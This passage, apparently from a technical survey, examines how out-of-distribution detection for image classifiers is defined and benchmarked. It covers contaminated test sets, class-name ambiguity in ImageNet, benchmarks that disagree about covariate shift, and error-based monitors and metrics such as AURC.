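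Near-OOD data may overlap with ID data, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is feasible. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) adapt the theory to commonly reported metrics and again find both impossibility theorems and practical settings where the premises of those theorems may fail. ID data cannot be used to tell which setting applies, because they contain no information about how close the OOD inputs come. That requires knowledge of the OOD inputs, some of which the theory already assumes, namely that their labels are missing from training.

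## Definitions based on unfamiliar classes

Fang and colleagues assume that OOD inputs are those whose labels are absent from training, and most benchmarks are built on the same assumption. If $Y$ is the list of training classes and $y$ is the class of the object in an image, the image is ID when $y \in Y$ and OOD when $y \notin Y$. For a classifier trained on cats and dogs, a horse is OOD and any dog is ID, however unusual it looks.

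This definition looks sharp because a class is either on the list or not. It also avoids the main difficulties with probability, since nobody has to estimate a density, choose coordinates or name an alternative distribution. Anyone who recognizes the object can apply the definition by looking at the picture.

In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2020) defend the definition on practical grounds. They argue that a classifier should keep working when the camera or the image compression changes, so a detector should flag only new kinds of object. Researchers disagree about this, as Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) note in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Ahmed and Courville's argument also requires specifying the task first. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object recognizer should just recognize the bed.

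Ahmed and Courville also consider a classifier trained only on lions and tigers that is shown a liger, the offspring of one of each. The liger is strictly OOD because "liger" is not on the list of classes. Yet they would want the classifier to divide its probability evenly between lion and tiger, which treats the liger as partly both. Knowing the animal's parents does not settle whether it is OOD, so the case is borderline. They note that such cases are hard to collect, and they recommend the simpler test of training on all but one class of a dataset and checking whether the detector flags the class left out.

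### Training classes in OOD test sets

Early benchmarks did not apply this definition, because they paired whole datasets without comparing the classes. Ahmed and Courville point out that Tiny-ImageNet, a common OOD set for CIFAR-10, also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a detector therefore had to tell CIFAR dogs from ImageNet dogs. When they rebuilt the benchmarks around classes, existing detectors did much worse, which suggests that the detectors had relied on small differences between the datasets. The *OpenOOD* benchmark later removed 1,207 Tiny-ImageNet images that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes.

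The problem is harder when ImageNet is the ID data because its 1,000 classes cover so much. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each common OOD test set and counted how many showed an ImageNet class. Some of these sets come from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection that includes the same 1,000 classes.

| OOD test set | Contents | Images showing an ImageNet class |
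|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Living things | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes | 53.4% |
| Textures | Patterned surfaces | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that fooled a classifier | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

The percentages exclude unclear images. Places had the most, 6.7% of its sample, so its share would be between about 56% and 62% depending on how one counted them. The unclear images are too few to explain the result.

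Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, the OOD set contains a class that is already an ImageNet class, or part of one. For example, Places has "hayfield" where ImageNet has "hay", and the largest group in Species, the fungi, largely coincides with ImageNet's "mushroom". Carefully comparing the two lists of classes can catch this. In incidental contamination, the OOD class doesn't overlap with ImageNet, but the photograph happens to show an ImageNet object as well, such as a plane in a picture of the sky, a plate next to a table knife, or a zebra in the texture class "striped". This is harder to find because someone has to look at every image.

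Incidental contamination also exposes a gap in the definition as stated above, which assumed that an image has one class. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found that a third of ImageNet's validation images show objects from several of its classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues use a stricter version for this reason. If $C(x)$ is the set of all classes visible in image $x$, then $x$ is OOD only if

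$$C(x) \cap Y = \varnothing,$$

so a single training class in the background makes the image ID.

Contamination penalizes good classifiers. One test photograph shows a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges, which are a class, in the background. A Vision Transformer, a relatively strong network, recognized the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, so the benchmark counted the image as a miss. The weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with so little confidence that the detector flagged the image, which the benchmark counted as a success.

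Contamination greatly inflates published error rates. For the Vision Transformer, removing the contaminated images from Species lowered FPR@95 by 25.6 percentage points with the softmax score and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis score, so the contamination had also understated the difference between the two detectors. Even a perfect detector, set to accept 95% of ID images, would accept about 54% of Species (0.95 × 57%), and all of those would count as misses.

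Researchers have been slow to abandon these test sets, and *ClusterMine* (2025) describes the suite that includes Places as still widely used. Object detection, in which a network draws boxes around the things it finds, had the same problem. Its standard benchmark counted every box drawn on an OOD image as an error, on the assumption that these images contained no training classes. In *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues found people and dining tables, both training classes, in the images. They removed the labeled cases automatically, then had to check the rest by hand because some pictures of a laid table had labels for the spoons and glasses but not for the table.

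Strict cleaning also has a drawback. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes an ImageNet photograph labeled "syringe" that a model classified as a hamster. The animal is a chinchilla, which is not an ImageNet class. Under the strict version, the image is ID because it shows a syringe. If a detector flagged it, the flag would count as a false alarm, even though it would have stopped a wrong answer about an unfamiliar animal.

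### Classes with unclear edges

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a clean test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and dropped any that might show an ImageNet object. They first had to decide what each ImageNet class covers, because the class names do not always make this clear.

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Each class is a set of supposed synonyms, such as "orangutan, orang, orangutang, Pongo pygmaeus". But *Pongo pygmaeus* is only the Bornean species, so a Sumatran orangutan fits the first three names but not the fourth. Bitterwolf and colleagues required that an OOD image fit none of a class's names, which excluded the Sumatran orangutan from NINCO. When they audited older test sets, they left out images that fit only some of a class's names, counting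 them as neither ID nor OOD. Knowing more about the animal would not settle its status, because the ambiguity is in the meaning of the class name.

Other classes were easier to rule on. Northern elephant seals, for example, are not sea lions because they lack external ears. Detectors still do badly on classes this close to the training data. The combination with the lowest average miss rate on NINCO, a Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis score, accepted as in-distribution 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks tend to mistake for sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which they mistake for bagels. A network trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, identified 92% of the fur seals correctly, so the images do contain enough information to distinguish them from sea lions.

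Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove unclear classes in advance. They started from the ImageNet-21K classes outside the usual 1,000 and discarded every class that WordNet places above or below one of those 1,000. For example, they discarded "frozen dessert" because it includes the ImageNet class "ice cream", so some of its pictures may show ice cream. The rule failed for living things because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones. Cattle are herbivores, for instance, but WordNet does not list them under "herbivore". Yang and colleagues therefore removed all organisms.

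Yang and colleagues then excluded classes whose images look like those of ImageNet classes. People can hardly tell a viola from a violin in a photograph unless the two are side by side, and nearly every picture labeled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is an ImageNet class. Unlike the orangutan, the viola has a correct answer that measuring the instrument would settle, even though the photograph lacks the evidence. After 20 hours of choosing classes and another six of checking images, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

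One of their exclusions raises a deeper problem, which is that the definition depends partly on the words someone chose for the classes. Suppose the only training classes are "dog" and "vehicle", and the classifier meets a cat. The cat is OOD because it belongs to neither class. However, the network only had to separate animals from vehicles, and it may have learned exactly that. In that case, the cat is an ID input of a type missing from the training photographs. Renaming the first class "animal" would turn the cat from OOD to ID without changing the training images or what the network learned from them.

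Yang and colleagues dealt with this by widening each ImageNet class to the broadest WordNet category that contained no other ImageNet class, and keeping only candidates outside the widened classes. In the example, "dog" would widen to something like "animal", so the benchmark would exclude the cat. This is a reasonable way to build a test set, but it does not settle whether a detector should flag the cat.

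### What detectors respond to

ImageNet-OOD comes from the same collection process as ImageNet, so its photographs differ from the ID ones mainly in what they show. Yang and colleagues used it to test nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the detectors. ASH-B modifies the network's features before computing a score, and the nearest-neighbor score measures the distance to similar training images in feature space.

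| Detector | ImageNet vs. ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet vs. OpenImage-O | Sketches of ImageNet classes vs. ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8% | 84.6% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 87.6% | 39.9% |
| ASH-B | 79.5% | 90.1% | 41.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 76.0% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbors | 59.3% | 76.0% | 26.3% |

On new classes in similar photographs (first column), newer methods barely improve on softmax, and some do much worse. The best of the nine methods reached 80.7%. On OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different source, ASH-B was 5.5 points ahead of softmax. Part of that lead may come from the change of source, though the two test sets also contain different classes.

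The last column is stronger evidence. A sketch of an ImageNet class is ID under the class definition, so a detector should give it a lower OOD score than a photograph of a new class. All nine detectors gave the sketch the higher score in more than half of the pairs. With the nearest-neighbor score, the photograph scored higher in only 26% of pairs. The older softmax baseline came closest to chance, so the newer methods responded more to the change of style than it did.

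Two smaller tests support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the network still recognized with 98% confidence. A detector called ViM ranked the original photograph as more ID than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but ranked the zoomed version above only 61.6% of them. They also ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights. Nothing can be ID or OOD for a network with no training data, so the detectors should perform at chance. They did so on the new classes, but they tended to flag blurred images as OOD and accept noisy ones as ID.

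These results apply only to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet alone, and to a test set without plants or animals. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that most feature-based detectors clearly beat softmax when used with a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. So newer methods can help detect new classes, but a high detector score is weak evidence that an image belongs to a new class.

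### The disputed images in ImageNet itself

All the test sets discussed so far use ImageNet's own validation images as ID. Volkov and colleagues relabeled all 50,000 of these images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. They had expected to finish the labeling guidelines before applying them, but the annotators kept finding cases that the guidelines did not cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun, and the team had to revise class definitions midway.

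The team also had to change the rule about which objects to label. At first, the annotators marked every object they could find, even a sock in a photograph of a fountain. This made the labels depend on how hard each person looked, so the team switched to objects that stand out on first viewing. The change can affect whether an image is ID under the strict version of the class definition. If "fountain" were not an ImageNet class, the photograph would be ID under the old rule, because of the sock, and possibly OOD under the new one.

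The annotators marked 474 images as showing no ImageNet class and another 2,123 as uncertain. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tried to resolve these 2,597 images. For each image, annotators had a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the ImageNet classes that looked most similar to the image, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original one. Two annotators judged every image independently. If they disagreed, a third joined them, and the image stayed unresolved unless all three agreed.

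| Earlier verdict | Images | OOD | ID | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The 655 OOD images form the new benchmark, which is very hard for detectors. The lowest FPR@95 across 30 classifiers and 21 detectors was 64.4%. The table below shows results for EVA02-L, one of the strongest classifiers, with the best detector for each test set.

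| Test set | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

All four test sets are meant to follow the same definition, and the few contaminated plant images cannot explain such large differences. A benchmark's builders can make the task easy or nearly impossible by their choice of unfamiliar classes. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that this choice affects results more than the choice of detector does. Some researchers, including Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore prefer a graded benchmark to a yes-or-no rule.

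Fi-ImageNet-1k is hard partly because people had already checked each of its images and accepted it as an example of some ImageNet class. The benchmark includes a tayra (a relative of the weasel) labeled "weasel" and a diesel locomotive labeled "electric locomotive". The error rate on such images is a poor estimate of how often a detector would fail on unfamiliar objects in general.

These images are OOD under the class definition but ID under the definition based on source, because they came through the same collection process as the other validation images. The training set may well contain tayras labeled as weasels too, although Volkov and colleagues checked only the validation set. If it does, the network has been trained to label tayras as weasels, and the tayra is unfamiliar only in that its correct name is missing from the list.

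Vision-language models, which compare an image with written labels, did somewhat better. SigLIP2-g, for example, missed 71.8% of the OOD images when it had only the names of the ImageNet classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues then asked GPT-5.4 to name 20 look-alikes for each class and had SigLIP2-g choose between these and the real classes, which lowered the miss rate to about 51%. No deployable combination did better. When they supplied the correct names of the OOD objects, the miss rate fell to 6.0%. As with the likelihood ratio, detection works well once someone has named the right alternative, but a deployed system does not have that name in advance.

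### What happens when a benchmark drops unresolved images

Rozumnyi and colleagues excluded the 980 unresolved images from both the ID and OOD sets. Removing these and the 655 OOD images from the original 50,000 leaves 48,365 ID images. NINCO also excludes ambiguous images. This is reasonable because nobody can say whether a detector was right about an image that has no agreed label.

The reported error rates then apply only to images on which annotators could agree. EVA02-L's miss rate of 65.0% means it missed about 426 of the 655 OOD images. If the 980 excluded images were also OOD, the miss rate at the same threshold would be between 26%, if the detector flagged all of them, and 86%, if it flagged none. If they were all ID instead and the detector flagged every one, its false alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 7%. These are extreme cases, but the published results cannot narrow the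 range because the experiments left these images out. A detector in use has to score every image, including those annotators would disagree about.

The exclusion also removes some images that are easy to classify under the definition. Rozumnyi and colleagues accepted an image as OOD only if they could name what it showed, so their "ambiguous" group includes corrupted images and images with no object. An image with no object is plainly OOD under the definition because it shows none of the training classes, even if no one can name what it does show.

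### Whether careful annotation is enough

A defender of the class definition can reply that most of these problems come from careless labeling, and there is good evidence for this. In a study by Vasudevan and colleagues, five reviewers examined 676 apparent mistakes by a strong ImageNet classifier and decided that 298 were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the original label. Discussion often changed the outcome because one reviewer had noticed something the others had missed. In one case, the classifier had called a yellow car a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and found the same model with the same license plate design.

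The counts from Fi-ImageNet-1k partly support the defense, because they show that careful annotation settles most cases. The annotators settled 1,617 of the 2,597 disputed images (62%), including more than half of those the earlier team had marked as uncertain. The remaining 980 are only 2% of the whole validation set.

Whether an image is OOD is much less clear near the boundary. Among the images that the annotators did not return to the ID set, three were unresolved for every two confirmed as OOD. Firm judgments can also change. Of the 474 images that trained annotators had firmly placed outside ImageNet's classes, the second team confirmed only 205 and found an ImageNet object in 197. Another careful review might well overturn some of the new judgments.

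Many of the 980 may not be borderline cases, because a sharper photograph or a second view would settle them, as with the viola. There are also borderline cases that are never recorded as unresolved, because annotators settle them by adopting a rule. The title of Vasudevan and colleagues' paper refers to dough becoming a bagel, and ImageNet has a class for each. If a classifier had only the bagel class, someone would have to decide at what stage of baking the dough stops being OOD, and a better photograph would not help. Bitterwolf and colleagues made a similar decision about the Sumatran orangutan, and a team that went by the scientific name would have counted the same photographs as OOD.

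## Changed conditions and definitions based on model error

A pencil sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog in thick fog are both ID under the class definition, because "dog" is a training class. A classifier trained only on clear photographs may still label either one a cat, in which case a flag would have helped anyone relying on its answer. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag such images, and their benchmarks reflect this disagreement.

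### The same images with opposite labels

ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs degraded with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at five levels of severity each. Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 of these images, spread evenly over the 75 combinations, to the ID test images in OpenOOD v1.5. They also added ImageNet-R, which has drawings and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of ordinary photographs of all 1,000 classes. In this "full-spectrum" test, a detector should accept familiar classes under any conditions and flag only new classes.

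Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, count corrupted images as OOD. Their benchmark, BROAD, covers new classes, computer-generated images, images showing several training classes at once, adversarial attacks (small pixel changes designed to fool a classifier) and corruptions. The corrupted images come from ImageNet-C and have defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow or altered brightness, all at the highest severity.

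These four corruptions at that severity should also supply about 530 of the 10,000 corrupted images in the full-spectrum test. If a detector flags one of these images, such as a dog under heavy artificial snow, the flag is a correct detection in BROAD but a false alarm in OpenOOD v1.5.

Results depend heavily on whether images with changed conditions count as ID or OOD. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. On near-OOD data, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 76.0% when only ordinary ImageNet photographs counted as ID, and 60.8% when images with changed conditions also did. Most methods lost more than 10%. In BROAD, softmax on a ResNet-50 separated corrupted images from clean ones with an AUROC of 86.7%, compared with 67.3% for new classes. All 17 existing detectors tested in BROAD did better on corruptions than on new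 classes with this network, although 14 of them did worse on corruptions with a Vision Transformer. A ResNet detector that is sensitive to snow and blur therefore scores higher in BROAD, where such images count as OOD, and lower in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, where they count as ID.

The treatment of covariate shift has also changed over time. According to Yang and colleagues in the ImageNet-OOD paper, a 2020 method first brought covariate shift into OOD detection and counted all covariate-shifted images as OOD, while later benchmarks counted them as ID. Usage is still unsettled. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts difficult photographs of known classes as ID in one experiment but calls sketches of known classes "closed-set OOD data" in a variant.

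### Reasons for accepting or flagging

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for accepting familiar objects under changed conditions. First, a person asked to sort dogs from cars would not call a blurry image of a dog unknown. Second, a system usually withholds the classifier's answer when the detector flags an input, so flagging every blurry image of a dog would discard the correct answers too.

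Li and colleagues add that engineers design networks to give the same answer when conditions change. A convolutional network, for example, responds in much the same way to a dog on the left of a picture and a dog on the right. Using such a network's predictions to detect changed conditions works against this design. They also found that training for detection can reduce accuracy. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, a method that adds sample OOD images and teaches the network to be uncertain about them, its accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions was more than 10% lower than with ordinary training.

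The case for accepting these images is weaker when the classifier gets them wrong. The ResNet-50 in OpenOOD v1.5 classified 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet test images correctly, but only 54.4% of the images that count as ID in the full-spectrum test. A detector with a perfect full-spectrum score would accept all of the latter, including the 45.6% that the classifier got wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' formal definition also seems to point the other way. It counts a distribution as OOD if nearly all its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has almost none. Ordinary photographs almost never contain noise as heavy as ImageNet-C's strongest setting, so the noisy images would probably be OOD. For image classification, though, they use the label to decide, which makes the same images ID.

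Guille-Escuret and colleagues accept that a correct answer is often better than a warning, but argue that a warning can be much easier to achieve. They chose the highest severity because classifiers struggle there. They also mention evidence that making a classifier robust to changed conditions may lower its accuracy on ordinary images, though researchers have not reached a consensus on this. Many detectors leave the classifier unchanged, which addresses the concern about outlier exposure. However, a detector that flags a correctly classified dog still discards a correct answer, whether or not the classifier was changed.

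Some applications need to flag an input even when the classifier labels it correctly. A system may need to tell generated images from real ones, and a security team may want to know about failed attacks. Other images have no single adequate label. A system that looks for dangerous objects could label a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat" and pass it as safe. BROAD therefore includes 2,000 photographs in which at least two training classes take up a substantial area. It counts them as OOD, although they are all ID under the strict class rule that Bitterwolf and colleagues used.

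Anthony and colleagues counted skin lesions with ink marks as OOD for a similar practical reason: the marks made their classifier less accurate. An image's records show whether it came from a new hospital or device, but they do not include ink marks, so only a detector that examines the image can catch them.

Most of these reasons concern consequences. Flagging the snowy dog is useful if the classifier predicted "cat" but wasteful if it predicted "dog". In both benchmarks, whether the image is labeled in-distribution or out-of-distribution doesn't depend on the classifier's prediction.

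### Out of model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose to label inputs by whether the classifier gets them right. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's answer for an input $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer. The scope of the model is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

$$D_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs. Everything outside $D_f$ is "out of model scope". A monitor is a component that runs alongside the classifier and rejects some of its answers, and the perfect monitor for $f$ is

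$$m_f^*(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \in D_f \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where 1 means "flag". Replacing $D_f$ with the set of ID inputs gives a perfect OOD detector instead. The table compares the verdicts for a classifier trained on cats and dogs.

| Input | Classifier's answer | Full-spectrum | BROAD | Out of model scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | Dog | Accept | Accept | Accept |
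| Clear photograph of a dog | Cat | Accept | Accept | **Flag** |
| Dog in heavy snow | Dog | Accept | **Flag** | Accept |
| Dog in heavy snow | Cat | Accept | **Flag** | **Flag** |
| Horse | Either | **Flag** | **Flag** | **Flag** |

All three rules flag the horse, because neither of the classifier's possible answers is correct. The two benchmarks disagree about the snowy dog, and the error rule gives the more useful result by flagging it only if the classifier gets it wrong. The error rule also flags the clear photograph that the classifier got wrong, though both benchmarks would accept it.

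Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection is only a substitute for catching errors, based on the assumption that a network does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. They consider the substitute unnecessary because anyone with labeled test images can run the classifier and check which answers are wrong. They also think the boundary of the ID data is too unclear to serve as a target, and illustrate this with photographs that grow brighter step by step.

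### How many errors a perfect OOD detector misses

To test the substitute, Guérin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers as ID data and paired each with nine OOD datasets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained ID test images altered by a brightness change, blur or coarser pixels, and three contained adversarial attacks. They tested all 27 pairs on two network architectures, a DenseNet and a ResNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

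They first simulated a perfect OOD detector by reading the ID and OOD labels directly, then measured its recall (the share of the classifier's errors that it flagged) and its precision (the share of its flags that fell on errors). Its precision was perfect on new classes because the classifier is always wrong about them, but its median recall over the 18 new-class scenarios was below 0.93. Recall was lower still on altered images and attacks, and precision fell too because the classifier got many of those images right.

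The new-class result partly follows from the setup. A perfect OOD detector misses only the mistakes that the classifier makes on ID images, so its recall depends on how many ID and OOD images are in the test. One ResNet in the study was 93.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, so it made about 630 errors on the 10,000 test images. The table shows how a perfect OOD detector performs as new classes become rarer.

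| New-class images added to 10,000 ID images | Errors in total | Errors flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,630 | 10,000 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1,630 | 1,000 | 61% |
| 100 | 730 | 100 | 14% |

The classifier and the detector are the same in every row. The 7% figure is therefore specific to the datasets in the study, and a system that rarely receives inputs from new classes could miss most of its errors even with perfect OOD detection.

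Guérin and colleagues also asked whether OOD tests identify the monitor that best catches errors. They compared six monitors: softmax, energy, Mahalanobis distance, Outside-the-Box, and two versions of ReAct. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags any input with features outside them. ReAct limits unusually large values inside the network before computing a softmax or energy score. For every pair of monitors, they tested whether one was consistently better across the 54 scenarios.

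The best-performing monitors differed depending on whether the target was model errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall when the target was errors, but not when it was OOD inputs. ReAct's advantage was also clearest when the target was errors. Someone who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues report the opposite. In BROAD, detectors that were good at finding corrupted or attacked images were generally also good at finding errors on them. The researchers conclude that it may not be necessary to sacrifice one aim for the other. However, their error test compares only shifted images that the classifier got wrong with clean images that it got right. The two targets disagree only on the images this leaves out, which are clean images the classifier got wrong and shifted images it got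 right. Excluding them makes agreement between the rankings much less surprising. The studies also differ in data and metrics, since BROAD uses ImageNet and AUROC, while Guérin and colleagues used smaller images and a fixed threshold for most monitors.

Whether a monitor targets OOD inputs or model errors also affects how it should be built. A network can misclassify some of its own training images, as one ResNet in the study did with 127 of 50,000. A monitor for OOD inputs should treat those images as normal, but a monitor for errors should not. When Guérin and colleagues left the misclassified images out, a simple version of Outside-the-Box drew tighter boxes. Its average recall for errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain was small but consistent across the 54 scenarios.

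### Failure detection

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make the same proposal under a different name. They observe that methods for OOD detection, misclassification detection, selective classification (letting a classifier decline to answer) and predictive uncertainty are all meant to catch a classifier's failures, but each field tests its methods in its own way. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears and is shown a breed of ape that was absent from its training data. Whether that ape is an outlier is largely a matter of opinion, but anyone can check whether the classifier called it a bear.

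They recommend AURC, a metric that accounts for both the classifier and the confidence score. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among those inputs. Lowering the required confidence raises coverage step by step, and AURC averages the risk over all the steps. Suppose a classifier gets three of four images right. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the risks are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4 as the system accepts one, two, three and four images, which average about 0.06. If the wrong answer has the highest confidence, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average about 0.52.

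AUROC can mislead here because some methods change the classifier, and so change which answers are wrong. Such a method could raise its AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. Its AURC would normally get worse, because the extra mistakes raise the risk at high coverage.

Jaeger and colleagues then compared methods from the separate fields on corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and new classes. The softmax baseline performed best overall. This suggests that part of the apparent progress since 2016 came from testing on a narrow range of OOD data, although the study is several years old.

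They make one exception to their protocol: when they test on new classes, they remove the familiar images that the classifier got wrong. They consider it a mistake to reward a detector for accepting those images, as a standard OOD test does, but penalizing it would shift the focus away from the new classes. The exception is sensible, and it implies that finding new classes can be worth measuring separately from catching errors.

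Averly and Chao took a similar approach in 2023. According to *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), they treat new classes and changed conditions together and aim to find the inputs that a deployed model predicts incorrectly, so whether to reject an input depends on the model.

A later study, *TrustLoRA* (2025), suggests that this target is hard to meet. It aims to accept images of familiar classes that the classifier labels correctly, and to reject misclassified ones along with images of new classes. In tests with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, changed conditions made it much harder to separate wrong answers from right ones. Known and unknown classes also became harder to tell apart, because confidence in the altered images varied widely whether or not the answer was right.

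### Difficulties with the error definition

Whether an input is in scope depends on the model, so replacing or retraining the model moves the boundary. On ordinary ImageNet test images, Zhang and colleagues report accuracies of 76.2% for a ResNet-50 and 81.6% for a Swin Transformer. So at least 5.4% of the images, or about 2,400 of the 45,000 in their test set, are in scope for the transformer but out of scope for the ResNet.

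Adversarial attacks give a more extreme example. Guille-Escuret and colleagues altered images to fool a Vision Transformer, which then classified only 0.4% of them correctly. A ResNet-50 classified 68.0% of them correctly, so most of the images are in scope for the ResNet-50 even though nearly all are out of scope for the Vision Transformer.

When the boundary is defined by model error, it moves as the model's mistakes change, as it should for someone who wants to protect one particular model. But nobody can publish a fixed list of out-of-scope images for others to test on, the way benchmarks do for new classes, because each team has to run its own classifier first to find out which images those are.

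A model can also be right by luck. Suppose noise hides an animal so completely that a cat-and-dog classifier can only guess. About half of its guesses will be right, so about half of these images are in scope. No detector could tell from the images which guesses are right, and a cautious user would want all of the images flagged anyway.

One could instead flag inputs on which the classifier is likely to be wrong. This requires choosing how high the probability of error must be to flag an input, and which other inputs are similar enough to use in estimating that probability. Guérin and colleagues mention a definition of this kind, under which a set of images is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a level the user chooses. They point out that the definition applies only to sets, not to single images.

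The error definition also assumes that every input has a correct answer, $\Omega(x)$. For the tayra photographs that ImageNet labels "weasel", the answer "weasel" matches the label, but a zoologist would call it wrong. For the picture of the knife and the hat, "hat" is true but misses what matters. Guérin and colleagues themselves ask whether one heavily brightened photograph still shows a dog. If that question has no definite answer, neither does the question of whether the classifier made an error, so the image is a borderline case under this definition too.

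For some users, errors are the wrong target. Zhang and colleagues list the discovery of new categories among the uses of OOD detection. Suppose a biologist wants to find unknown species in the example with 10,000 familiar images and 100 new ones. A perfect error monitor would flag 730 images, but 630 of them would show familiar animals that the classifier had mislabeled. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* makes a related objection for people who want to find changed conditions for their own sake. They may have no reliable classifier whose errors could define the target.

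### Uncertainty about a label and about a source

Li and colleagues raise a different problem, about the information available to a detector. A classifier's probabilities express its uncertainty about which training class is correct. This is separate from uncertainty about whether the input came from a different distribution, and either can be high without the other.

ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes are ID by source, but a classifier tends to have low confidence in any one class. Li and colleagues found that logit-based detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 when separating such photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. Confidence can also be high on OOD images. For a class of striped textures, networks' confidence was as high as for ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the detectors did about as well as chance. Contamination may explain a little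 of this, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found a zebra, which is an ImageNet class, among the striped textures.

Better estimates of uncertainty do not solve this problem. Some researchers recommend using epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model itself that comes from limited data. Li and colleagues respond that a model with unlimited ID data would have no epistemic uncertainty, so defining OOD inputs by that uncertainty would lead to the absurd conclusion that they no longer exist. In their experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, the benefit of estimating epistemic uncertainty shrank as they added training data.

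Feature-based detectors have a different problem, because a network's features may not clearly separate ID from OOD inputs. To test this, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", on both ID and OOD features. A real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so the researchers treat the oracle's score on new examples as the best any feature-based detector could achieve. Even the oracle could not clearly separate ID from OOD inputs on difficult OOD datasets. On ImageNet-OOD, more than 5% of the error remained for the largest network they tried, which had been pretrained on internet-scale data.

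They call this remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary through the feature space, and a curved boundary might separate some of the features the classifier confuses. The experiment does show that much of the information needed to recognize some new classes is either missing from the features or hard to extract.

Li and colleagues used a second oracle to measure how much irrelevant features hurt a detector's performance. The Mahalanobis score combines all the features of an image, but only some help identify a given kind of OOD input. When they used the OOD data to select the most helpful directions in feature space, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But with one Vision Transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognizing textures and plants. The right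 choice of directions therefore depends on the OOD data, as the right choice did with the likelihood ratio.

The test in which a network was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks and then given dogs is a simple case of missing information. The network had learned its task well, classifying its three training classes with about 95% accuracy. However, its features for dogs almost completely overlapped those for cats, which explains why the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was only 0.537.

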